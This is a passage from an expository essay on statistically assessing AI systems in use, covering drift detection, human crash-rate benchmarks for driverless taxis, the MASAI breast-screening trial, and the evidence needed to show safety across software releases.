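*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to control the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It uses a *confidence sequence*, a range that remains valid however often someone checks it. The alarm goes off when the lowest plausible average error in use exceeds the highest plausible average error before release by more than a tolerance. With labels, a hospital can hold the total chance of a false alarm to 5 percent without assuming anything about how the data change.

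A method that averages all errors since release detects a decline more slowly than a CUSUM chart, especially late in a system's life. Suppose a model makes 5 percent errors for 10,000 cases and then 10 percent for the next 1,000. The average has risen only to about 5.5 percent. A CUSUM chart would probably have signaled the change within a few hundred cases, but it will eventually give a false alarm. CUSUM is usually the better choice for a sepsis model, because a missed decline can kill patients, while a false alarm takes up some staff time.

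Amoukou and colleagues extend their method to unlabeled data by training a second model to recognise cases on which the first is likely to make large errors. The second model predicted the exact error poorly, but in their experiments it still identified between 40 and 90 percent of the high-error cases. The false-alarm guarantee then holds only if the second model does not wrongly flag a larger share of cases in use than it did before release. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this condition in realistic tests, but a hospital without labels could not check whether it was met.

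### Early signs in vehicles

A driverless taxi company can detect a fall in performance sooner by tracking hard braking, near misses, sudden swerves and requests for remote help, which are all much more common than crashes. Suppose a fleet drives 3 million miles a week and brakes hard once every 10,000 miles. It will record about 300 hard stops a week, with random variation of about 17 either way. A 20 percent rise would add 60, enough to notice within a week. At the rate Waymo reports, the same fleet would have about two injury crashes a week, so equally clear evidence of a 20 percent rise in those crashes would take about 150 weeks to collect.

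Early signs such as hard braking are useful only while their relation to harm stays the same. A release that brakes more gently may reduce the number of hard-braking events without making anyone safer, and one that brakes earlier for pedestrians may increase it while preventing injuries. A taxi that fails to detect a pedestrian does not brake, so the failure adds nothing to the count. Hard braking is therefore a good reason to look at recordings, but it is a poor substitute for counting injuries. Driver interventions in supervised cars have a similar weakness, because a driver who has come to trust the software may intervene less often.

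Separate charts for each release, road type and weather condition keep the comparison fair when the company changes where its cars drive, but each chart has less data.

### What an alarm should trigger

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which discusses AI systems that judge the work of other clinical AI, recommends a review in proportion to the risk when a threshold is crossed, a known failure returns or someone reports serious harm. The best response depends on the cause, which cannot be determined from the alarm alone, so the review should cover the judging system and its scoring rules as well as the AI under evaluation and the mix of patients.

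| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Chance variation | Record the false alarm, restart the chart and leave the system alone |
| A broken sensor, or a laboratory test reported in new units | Repair the input, and restrict use until it works |
| A change in how staff record diagnoses | Correct the labels before judging or retraining the model |
| A regression in a new release | Roll back to the old release, or repair the new one |
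| Drift in the patients or the roads | Recalibrate or retrain, then test the new version before release |

Rolling back works only if the old release was better. It does not help with drift, because the old release will run under the same changed conditions. Retraining can deal with drift, but if the labels are wrong, the new model will learn the errors in them.

Investigators need records to tell these causes apart. In the FAMOS study, the system kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days. The researchers extracted one site's data after that period, so they could not reanalyse the site's inputs or the AI's outputs. A hospital whose labels take six months to arrive should keep the inputs, outputs and software version for each case for more than six months.

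Sometimes the operator has to act before it has a fix, as Waymo did when it restricted its taxis the day one of them drove onto a flooded road. Restriction makes sense when the possible harm is severe and the operator can do without the system for a while.

Switching off a medical model can itself be dangerous. If a sepsis model that used to catch 40 of 50 patients now catches 30, turning it off may leave some of those 30 without timely treatment. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* advises checking before release that a fallback works, because disabling an AI that blocks unsafe outputs or directs urgent cases may remove a safeguard. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, about a model used by the US Veterans Health Administration, links finding the cause of drift with not withdrawing a useful algorithm too early.

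After a repair, the operator should restart the chart with the error rate it expects from the new release. If it sets that rate too high, perhaps by including cases from the period of decline, poor performance will look normal on the chart and the next fall will be harder to detect.

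## What the human error rate is

A control chart compares a system with its own past, but testing the argument's fourth premise, that the error rate will fall below the human rate, requires a comparison with people. Researchers can get very different human rates for the same city. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo estimates 6.71. A driverless fleet with 3 injury crashes per million miles would be much worse than people by the IIHS figure and much better by Waymo's.

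Both figures come from police records. They differ because the researchers made different choices about which crashes and which streets to count.

### Building a driving benchmark

The human crash rate depends on what counts as a crash. Until June 2025, US rules made driverless-car companies report any contact, however slight, whereas most human crashes enter the records only if the police write a report. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, looked for a human rate that included such minor contacts. Police records, corrected for unreported crashes, gave 9.67 crashes per million miles. A study of privately owned cars fitted with sensors gave 20.2, and one of San Francisco vehicles used mostly for ride-hailing gave 64.9. The researchers, who work for Waymo, judged the comparison of minor crashes inconclusive but the reduction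 in injury crashes clear. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) shows a similar spread for San Francisco, with 15.5 crashes per million miles for Uber drivers and much higher rates in two estimates that research institutes prepared for Cruise.

Counting only injury crashes avoids much of this problem, but it leaves fewer crashes to analyse. Teoh and colleagues instead read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, disregarding damage to expensive sensors. They concluded that 78 percent would not have been reported. These judgments are subjective, and they rely on accounts that the companies wrote themselves. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to make similar judgments. The model classed 7.5 percent of the crashes with a recorded injury as not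 reportable because the company's account never mentioned the injury.

The human crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022 the US had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A company counts its own cars' crashes and miles, so its fleet's rate should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

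Researchers then correct the recorded rate for unreported crashes. The US road safety regulator estimates that the police do not hear of 32 percent of injury crashes, so researchers divide the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent. The 32 percent figure is a national estimate without a confidence interval, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. Waymo does not apply the correction to crashes that cause serious injuries or set off an airbag, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse in those comparisons.

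The human benchmark has to reflect where the fleet drives. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method Waymo uses, which divides a city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each by the fleet's mileage there. The same principle applies across cities. The San Francisco Bay Area accounts for 30 percent of Waymo's driverless miles but 54 percent of the injury crashes human drivers would be expected to have over all those miles. If Waymo drove only in Phoenix, its human benchmark would be 1.95 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77.

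These choices explain most of the gap between the two San Francisco figures. Teoh and colleagues used uncorrected police reports from the whole urban area. Kusano and colleagues used reports from San Francisco alone, which gave 3.98, and correcting for unreported crashes raised that to 5.82. The rest of the rise to 6.71 probably comes from newer data and from weighting towards the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo's advantage in injury crashes is smaller in San Francisco than in any other city by the IIHS benchmark, but larger than in any other city by Waymo's own. Across all cities, the two methods give almost the same reduction, 81 and 82 percent.

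### An example in which every choice matters

Suppose a driverless fleet covers 20 million miles in a city and has 300 contacts of any kind, 50 of which injure someone. Its injury crash rate is 2.5 per million miles.

Police records show 0.9 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers. Each crash involves an average of 1.8 vehicles, which gives 1.62 crashed vehicles per million miles. Dividing by 0.68 raises this rate to 2.38, which is the weighted average of 3.7 downtown, where people do 40 percent of their driving, and 1.5 elsewhere. The fleet does 60 percent of its driving downtown, so its benchmark is 0.6 × 3.7 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.82 crashed vehicles per million miles.

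| Comparison | Fleet | People | Verdict on the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four choices matched | 2.5 | 2.82 | 11% better |
| Fleet's figure includes every minor contact | 15 | 2.82 | More than five times worse |
| Human figure counts crashes instead of crashed vehicles | 2.5 | 1.57 | 60% worse |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 2.5 | 1.92 | 30% worse |
| No weighting by where the fleet drives | 2.5 | 2.38 | 5% worse |

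Any one of the four mistakes reverses the conclusion. With only 50 injury crashes, chance could also explain the 11 percent advantage. These choices matter less when a system's error rate is much lower than people's. For example, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 percent below the human rate without any correction for unreported crashes.

### Empty cars and avoided conditions

Driverless taxis often travel with nobody inside. *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) found that Waymo's cars carried a passenger for only about 54 percent of their miles in California up to the end of 2025. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, so part of the reason Waymo has fewer injury crashes is that its cars are often empty.

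Jang estimated how large that part might be. In the crashes he compared, someone was hurt in 66 percent of those involving human drivers and 28 percent of those involving driverless cars. When the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44 percent. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 percent of the gap in severity. This estimate covers only how harmful the crashes were, not how often they happened.

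Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board. Its reduction in airbag crashes is 82 percent, the same as for injury crashes, which is good evidence that the cars do crash less. A passenger might still prefer a rate per mile driven with a passenger on board. If 54 percent of miles carried a passenger in every city, Waymo's rate would rise from 0.67 to 1.24 injury crashes per million miles, which is 67 percent below the human benchmark instead of 82 percent. But human ride-hail drivers also drive more than 40 percent of their miles without a fare, by one estimate that Abdelhalim cites, so a comparison with them would need the same adjustment on both sides.

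Waymo and the IIHS researchers both left freeways out of the human crash figures because the driverless miles they studied were on other roads. This makes the comparison fair, but the result cannot be applied to freeways, where 22 percent of the human crashes in the IIHS data occurred. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, has since provided separate human benchmarks for freeways.

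Weather and time of day are harder to adjust for because nobody has human mileage broken down by either. In 2023 Waymo's taxis did not operate in thick fog or heavy rain, but human crashes in such weather stayed in the benchmark, which favoured the taxis. Night driving may have the opposite effect. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo does more of its driving at night than people do, its benchmark is too low. In the IIHS study, 41 percent of the Waymo crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of the human ones.

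### Average drivers, attentive drivers and new cars

The average human crash rate includes crashes by people who are drunk, looking at a phone or driving aggressively. Teoh and colleagues point out that it measures how people actually drive rather than how well a person could drive. They consider both standards legitimate, and add that beating the average does not make a driverless car "safe".

A driverless fleet can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose the average driver has 4 crashes per million miles, and impaired or distracted people drive 5 percent of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as everyone else. The other drivers then have about 2.8 crashes per million miles (4 ÷ 1.45). A fleet with 3 crashes per million miles would be safer than the average driver but less safe than a sober, attentive one.

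Nobody can do this calculation reliably with real data. Police reports show how many crashes involved a drunk driver, but not how many miles drunk drivers covered without crashing. Waymo's research on avoiding collisions uses an attentive driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), as a standard. The company says it cannot turn this standard into a crash rate because no one knows how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive.

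The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury than human-driven vehicles overall. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent when compared with drivers of newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, who are a somewhat better group.

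Based on these figures, the newer cars had roughly 14 percent fewer property claims and 20 percent fewer injury claims than the average car, so modern safety equipment can explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage. Liability claims are also a useful measure because they concern harm for which someone holds the insured vehicle responsible. A taxi hit from behind while waiting at a light would not usually add to Waymo's total. But the drivers of newer cars still include drunk and distracted people, so the study cannot establish how Waymo compares with an attentive driver. Waymo also took part in the study, which is another reason to want independent replication.

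The right standard depends on the decision. A city that wants to know whether driverless taxis will reduce injuries should compare them with the drivers they would replace, who may not be average. A driverless taxi might replace a drunk driver going home from a bar or a sober professional taking someone to the airport. Waymo says that no public source gives crash rates and mileage for taxi and ride-hail drivers across a wide range of outcomes. An engineer who wants to know whether a particular crash reveals a defect should ask what an attentive driver would have done.

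Much of the public disagreement is about which of these questions to ask. After the IIHS study came out, Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. He is right that a city loses lives by rejecting an imperfect system that is safer than its present drivers. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) called the human average "an unlivable standard" and argued for investment in public transport, an alternative that is far safer than either human-driven or automated cars.

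### Counting doctors' errors

To count a doctor's errors, researchers need the correct diagnosis for every patient, and other doctors' opinions are often the best they have. Suppose each doctor is right about 90 percent of scans, and their mistakes are independent. If researchers treat one doctor's answers as the truth, a second doctor will appear to be right only 82 percent of the time, because the two will agree when both are right (81 percent) or both are wrong (1 percent). An AI that is right 95 percent of the time will score 86 percent. An AI that has learned to copy the first doctor, including the mistakes, could score 100 percent while being no better than that doctor.

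If their mistakes were independent, the majority of a panel of three such doctors would be right about 97 percent of the time, and a fourth doctor would agree with that majority 88 percent of the time. But real doctors tend to find the same cases difficult, so a panel improves on one doctor by less than this. The measured human error rate therefore depends partly on who supplied the answers. A later diagnosis is usually better evidence than an opinion, but some diseases are never diagnosed.

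Evaluators can compare the AI with a doctor, or compare a doctor who has the AI with one who does not, and the two comparisons can give different results. Suppose a radiologist misses 20 of 100 cancers and an AI misses 25, but both miss only 8 of the same cancers. The AI does worse on its own, but a radiologist who accepted all its correct findings would miss only those 8. An AI can also outperform radiologists on its own but make no difference in practice because they dismiss its warnings. Both comparisons must also count false alarms, since a radiologist who acts on every warning will call back more healthy patients for more tests.

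Comparing the AI alone with a doctor is appropriate if the AI will replace the doctor. For an advisory tool, such as the sepsis model, the useful comparison is between care with and without the tool.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The MASAI trial made that second kind of comparison. It randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

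The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. This count is a better standard than a panel's opinion, but it is imperfect. Some interval cancers were too small to see at screening or had not begun to grow, and a missed cancer that stays hidden for more than two years does not count as an error.

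*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the trial's final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase, so the trial did not show a reduction, although ecancer and an AusDoc headline reported one of 12 percent. The trial was designed to show that AI was not more than 20 percent worse, and it narrowly did so.

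The trial gave stronger evidence that AI helped radiologists find cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. These percentages imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and about 260 without it, but the AI group had only slightly fewer interval cancers, about 82 compared with 93. Most of the rise in sensitivity therefore came from cancers that would not otherwise have appeared as interval cancers during the trial. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up would help to distinguish the harmless cancers from those worth finding early.

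MASAI is good evidence that Swedish screening can use AI to reduce radiologists' work without a large loss of safety. It does not give an error rate for the AI alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The human benchmark was also demanding, since two radiologists together should miss fewer cancers than one would. The trial compared two ways of working over the same period, so it is not evidence that the software improved with experience.

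### Errors few people would make

A person and a machine with the same crash rate can be dangerous in different ways. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. Teoh said in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) that Waymo's cars "have never run off the road into trees". But few attentive people would make the mistake that led a Cruise taxi to drag a pedestrian who was already lying under it.

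There is a strong case for ignoring the difference between familiar human errors and strange machine ones. An injured pedestrian is no better off because the mistake was a familiar one, and a city that rejects the safer system because its errors are strange will have more injuries. If human drivers would kill ten people over some distance and driverless cars would kill four, switching saves six lives, even if an attentive person would have avoided three of the four deaths.

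But the average leaves out some things that matter. A faulty release puts the same fault into thousands of cars at once, as Waymo's school-bus recall showed, whereas drunk drivers don't all make the same mistake on the same day. People also protect themselves by predicting what drivers will do. A cyclist who has made eye contact with a driver can usually expect the driver to wait, but has no similar experience for predicting a machine that may fail for reasons no person would. Some unusual errors never enter the crash statistics. Streetsblog notes that the IIHS study did not cover taxis that pass school buses or block emergency vehicles, although someone can die if an ambulance arrives late.

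A lower average error rate is a good reason to prefer a machine to the people it replaces, provided that the benchmark is sound, but it does little to justify tolerating a particular fault that an attentive person would have avoided and an engineer could fix. Kusano and colleagues similarly write that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself establish that a system is free of unreasonable risk. In medicine, a person kept in the process can catch some of these errors. A radiologist who reads a mammogram with a low AI score may still see an obvious tumour that the software missed, although one who has come to trust the score may look less carefully.

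## How much field evidence is enough

The argument's fifth premise is that showing a system beats a human benchmark, even a sound one, requires enough exposure to rule out luck. A large taxi fleet could need from a few days to several centuries of driving, depending on how rare the harm is and how small a difference the comparison has to detect.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system causes some harm at a constant rate of r events per mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without an event is (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives

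e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

After n miles without an event, the 95 percent upper limit on the event rate is about 3/n per mile, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, a clean record over n miles would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which would have to be driven without a death. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which popularized this figure, calculates that 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the distance.

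A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would almost certainly fail this test, because it would average three deaths over 275 million miles. Even a fleet 80 percent safer would have a 45 percent chance of at least one death over that distance. After one death, the upper limit on the death rate rises to about 4.7/n for n miles driven, so the fleet needs 435 million miles to support the same claim.

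By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, but reaching RAND's number would not settle whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The number applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and it is based on a national rate of traffic deaths that includes freeways and rural roads. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to detect a difference in fatal crashes in the areas where it drives.

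The rule also works for counts other than miles. If an army investigates 300 strikes that a targeting system proposed and finds no civilian deaths, the upper limit on the share of strikes that kill civilians is one in 100. If it investigated only 30 of the 300, the limit is about one in ten, because it doesn't know whether the other 270 killed civilians.

### When failures do occur

Real systems fail sometimes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its failure rate and to show that that rate was lower than the human rate. All figures in the table use 95 percent confidence.

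| What the driving has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, given no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

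The last row also requires 80 percent *power*, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With r₀ as the human rate and r₁ as the fleet's true rate, the formula is

n = r₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (r₀ − r₁))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of declaring an improvement that does not exist, and the 0.842 sets the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real improvement. Without the 0.842, the distance needed to compare deaths falls from 11 billion miles to 5 billion, but the test would miss a real 20 percent improvement half the time. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so small improvements take far more miles to prove. If the fleet were only 5 percent safer than people, the comparison of deaths would take 215 billion miles.

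Kalra and Paddock considered even these numbers optimistic because they treated the human rate as fixed and known, when it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Waymo correctly points out that chance variation in the human rate hardly matters, since people drive billions of miles in its cities and almost all the statistical uncertainty comes from its own fleet's smaller mileage. But more human mileage does not fix a benchmark based on the wrong crashes or the wrong streets.

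### The limits of testing

Engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. Regulators commonly expect a critical aircraft system to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The requirement is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

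Testing cannot show that software meets such a strict reliability requirement. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time between failures would be about 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running continuously, engineers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

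Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a failure-free record implies about the future. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer has no other information, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand hours without failure therefore give only a 50% chance of another thousand.

Both papers also tested an early version of the claim that systems learn from experience. *Reliability growth models* use the times between past failures to predict how reliable software will become as engineers fix its faults. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose chance of failing on an input had fallen from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six stages of repair. If that trend had continued, the program would have met the aviation requirement after 23 repairs, but just finding the last fault would have taken about 340,000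 years.

Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because frequent faults show up first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time to the next failure rose from 289 units at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th, but this required nearly twelve times as much total testing time. They cite earlier evidence that in some large systems about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also warn that the harm from a bad fix has no upper bound. In some old systems, the next fix is as likely to make things worse as better.

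Field evidence is easier to gather for driving than for flying. At an average of 25 mph, the American road death rate per hour is roughly 270 times the aviation limit, and a taxi company can put thousands of identical cars on the road. Field evidence alone can be enough for injury crashes, which are far more common than deaths, but the death rate is near the limit of what a large fleet can measure.

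### Adding prior evidence

Engineers know something about a car before it goes on the road, and Bayesian inference combines what they already believe with what happens in use. It starts from a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the results. When failures are rare, the results change the prior little, so an optimistic prior can produce an optimistic conclusion that the driving data do not support.

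Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which does not require the assessor to supply a complete prior. The assessor can instead state a partial belief, such as 90 percent confidence that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The method then finds the least favourable prior that fits this belief. If the car has had no fatal crashes, that prior gives a 90 percent chance that the car is exactly 100 times safer than human drivers and a 10 percent chance that it is very slightly less safe.

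The odds that the car is safe therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires 19 to 1. Over n miles without a death, the odds grow by a factor of e^(n × d), where d is the difference between the two death rates, 1.079 per 100 million miles. Reaching 19 to 1 takes ln(19/9)/d, or about 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor who starts with 10 percent confidence has odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles, considerably more than RAND's figure.

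By the same formula, an assessor who was already 95 percent confident would need no driving, so the reasons for the prior matter as much as the miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it partly on simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car safely, which engineers can verify by conventional means. Littlewood and Strigini were doubtful about such beliefs in general. They thought a good development record and a clean test together would justify somewhat more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

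A single death greatly increases the mileage needed to show that a car is safe under the conservative method. Suppose a car has had one fatal crash and its maker wants to show a death rate below about 40 percent of the human rate. Starting from 90 percent confidence, the maker needs 3.9 billion miles. An ordinary Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely at the start needs 1.15 billion. The conservative prior allows for the possibility that a safe car is nearly perfect. Such a car would almost never have a fatal crash, so a death is strong evidence against the belief that the car is safe.

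These calculations also assume that miles are independent, but ten thousand trips through one easy junction are weaker evidence than the same distance on varied roads. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative approach to tests that may resemble one another.

### Every update changes the system

A clean record takes time to build, and the maker keeps changing the software in the meantime. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) sets the strict rule that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version of the software tested. Under that rule, a company that updates its cars every few weeks would have to start collecting evidence again after each update.

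Waymo instead pools all its driverless miles, arguing that dividing them by release would reduce statistical power. It notes that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown, and that researchers have long grouped different manufacturers' products when studying technologies such as automatic emergency braking.

Pooling data across releases is a reasonable way to estimate how many injuries the fleet has prevented so far, but a poor way to judge the newest release. Suppose a release doubles Waymo's injury crash rate from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles and drives 16 million miles before being replaced. It would have about 21 injury crashes instead of 11. The increase would stand out in the release's own record, but it would raise the pooled rate only from 0.67 to 0.71.

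Insurers have to price software that has hardly been driven, so they need something between pooling all the evidence and starting again. They traditionally use a *credibility weight*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far to trust a customer's own record over the group average. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applies the idea to 648 Waymo crashes of all reportable kinds between June 2025 and April 2026. Phoenix had 2.90 crashes per million miles, against 5.59 for the four cities together. Phoenix's weight was 0.455, so its estimated rate is 0.455 × 2.90 + 0.545 × 5.59 = 4.37 crashes per million miles. Austin, with far fewer miles, had a weight of about 0.12.

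Jang's full model also gives each software version its own effect:

log(crash rate) = baseline + driving conditions + city effect + version effect + effect of that version in that city

The last term allows for software that works better on Phoenix's wide streets than in San Francisco. The model assumes that versions are similar to one another, so the estimate for a version with few miles stays close to the average until that version has enough data to move it.

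Public data are too coarse for the model to compare versions properly. The crash reports contain only three version labels, and one covers about 99 percent of the crashes. Waymo introduced and repaired its school-bus fault within the period Jang studied, but nearly all the crashes before and after the repair carry the same label. The model estimates a crash rate about 14 times as high for the common version as for an older one. But Jang had no mileage for each version, so the gap may reflect how the model divided the miles among versions rather than a difference in safety.

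The calculation would be simple if mileage were known for each release. Suppose the true crash rates of Waymo's releases typically differ from 0.67 per million miles by about 20 percent. The credibility weight is then n/(n + 37), where n is the release's mileage in millions. A release with 16 crashes in its first 16 million miles has a raw rate of 1.0 and a weight of 0.30, so its estimated rate is 0.77. If releases typically differ by 50 percent instead, the weight is 0.73 and the estimate is 0.91. The estimate therefore depends on how much releases vary, which outsiders do not know. Past variation is also the least reliable guide when a release is seriously worse than earlier ones.

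### Better than people, or better than the last release

Jang reports that Waymo had driven a total of 170.7 million miles through December 2025. The difference between that figure and Waymo's later total implies roughly 4 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the company can compare its cars with human drivers much faster than it can compare two of its own releases.

For two releases with true rates r₁ and r₂, the distance that each has to drive is

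n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

The formula uses 1.96 instead of 1.645 because the new release could be worse as well as better. If the old release has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the new one has 0.536, which is 20 percent fewer, then n = 7.85 × 1.206/0.134², or about 530 million miles.

| What Waymo would want to show | Miles needed | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
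| A new release has 10 percent fewer injury crashes than the last | 2.2 billion on each release | Nearly 11 years per release |
| 20 percent fewer than the last | 530 million on each | Two and a half years per release |
| 50 percent fewer than the last | 70 million on each | Four months per release |
| 80 percent fewer than human drivers, who have 3.77 per million miles | About 2 million | Half a week |

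Over 2 million miles, human drivers would have seven or eight injury crashes and the automated fleet would have one or two. A gap that wide is rarely due to chance. Detecting a 20% difference between two software releases takes far more data. Distinguishing a rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles from 0.536 takes about 640 crashes across the two releases.

If each release stays in use for two months, it drives about 35 million miles. A real 20 percent improvement would then reach statistical significance only about one time in nine. A company could improve its system with every release and be unable to prove it for any of them, or the system could slowly get worse without the crash statistics showing it. Comparing longer periods that each cover many releases can show whether the system has improved overall, provided the roads and conditions are comparable.

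The safer a system gets, the more miles it takes to show further improvement. A fleet that crashed as often as people do would need about 94 million miles per release to show a 20 percent improvement, less than a fifth of what Waymo needs. Serious injuries are even rarer, so at the rate Waymo reports, showing a 20 percent reduction between releases would take more than 30 billion miles on each.

It is much easier to check that a new release still has a lower injury rate than human drivers. To match the human rate, the release would have to be more than five times as dangerous as Waymo's average, and a week of full-fleet driving would normally be enough to rule that out. For deaths, even the comparison with human drivers requires data from many releases. If the cars were 80 percent safer than the national average, an adequate test would take about 660 million miles, or more than three years.

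Hospitals have far more errors to count but fewer labels. Suppose a new version of a sepsis model misses 16 percent of cases instead of 20 percent. Detecting the difference with 80 percent power takes about 1,450 patients with sepsis for each version. A hospital that scores 20 patients a day, one of whom has sepsis, would need four years per version. If such hospitals shared their labels, five would need less than ten months per version, and fifty would need a month.

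### When old evidence still counts

The surer an assessor is that a new release is no worse than the old one, the more of the old version's record can count toward it. Zhao and colleagues calculated this for a car whose old version had driven 69 million miles without a death, enough in their example for 95 percent confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further driving. At 99 percent certainty it needs 19 million miles without a death, and at 80 percent about 170 million.

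The last figure is larger than the 69 million miles the old version needed because the assessor had strong evidence that the old design was extremely safe, but has only a weaker belief connecting the new version to it. More driving by the old version would help very little. By the same formula, an assessor with 80 percent certainty would need at least 160 million miles from the new version, no matter how far the old one had driven. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds a similar ceiling when a car moves to a new operating domain, and leaves software updates for later work.

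An engineer therefore needs a specific reason to believe that an update did no harm. If the software for the passenger's screen cannot affect the driving software, the car's earlier driving record should still count after a change to the screen. That record may no longer apply after engineers retrain the component that predicts what other road users will do, because much of the car's behaviour depends on that component. Waymo's school-bus fault arose from such a change, in a feature that had worked before. Some of the old evidence can still apply if the emergency-stop system is unchanged, but Zhao and colleagues note that a new driving model changes which failures that system has to catch.

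*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposes labelling each piece of evidence with its version and the versions of everything it depends on, so that software can find what an update has made out of date. Changes outside the system can also make evidence obsolete. For example, a hospital that redefines sepsis may have to reassess a model that hasn't changed. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) distinguishes changes in the system, in how people use it, and in how assessors judge correctness, because each can invalidate a different part of an assessment.

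### Safety cases and simulation

Crash statistics arrive too late to be used in approving a release, so developers rely on a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo's safety case establishes before release what is safe enough, and the company says its crash comparisons are not meant to do this.

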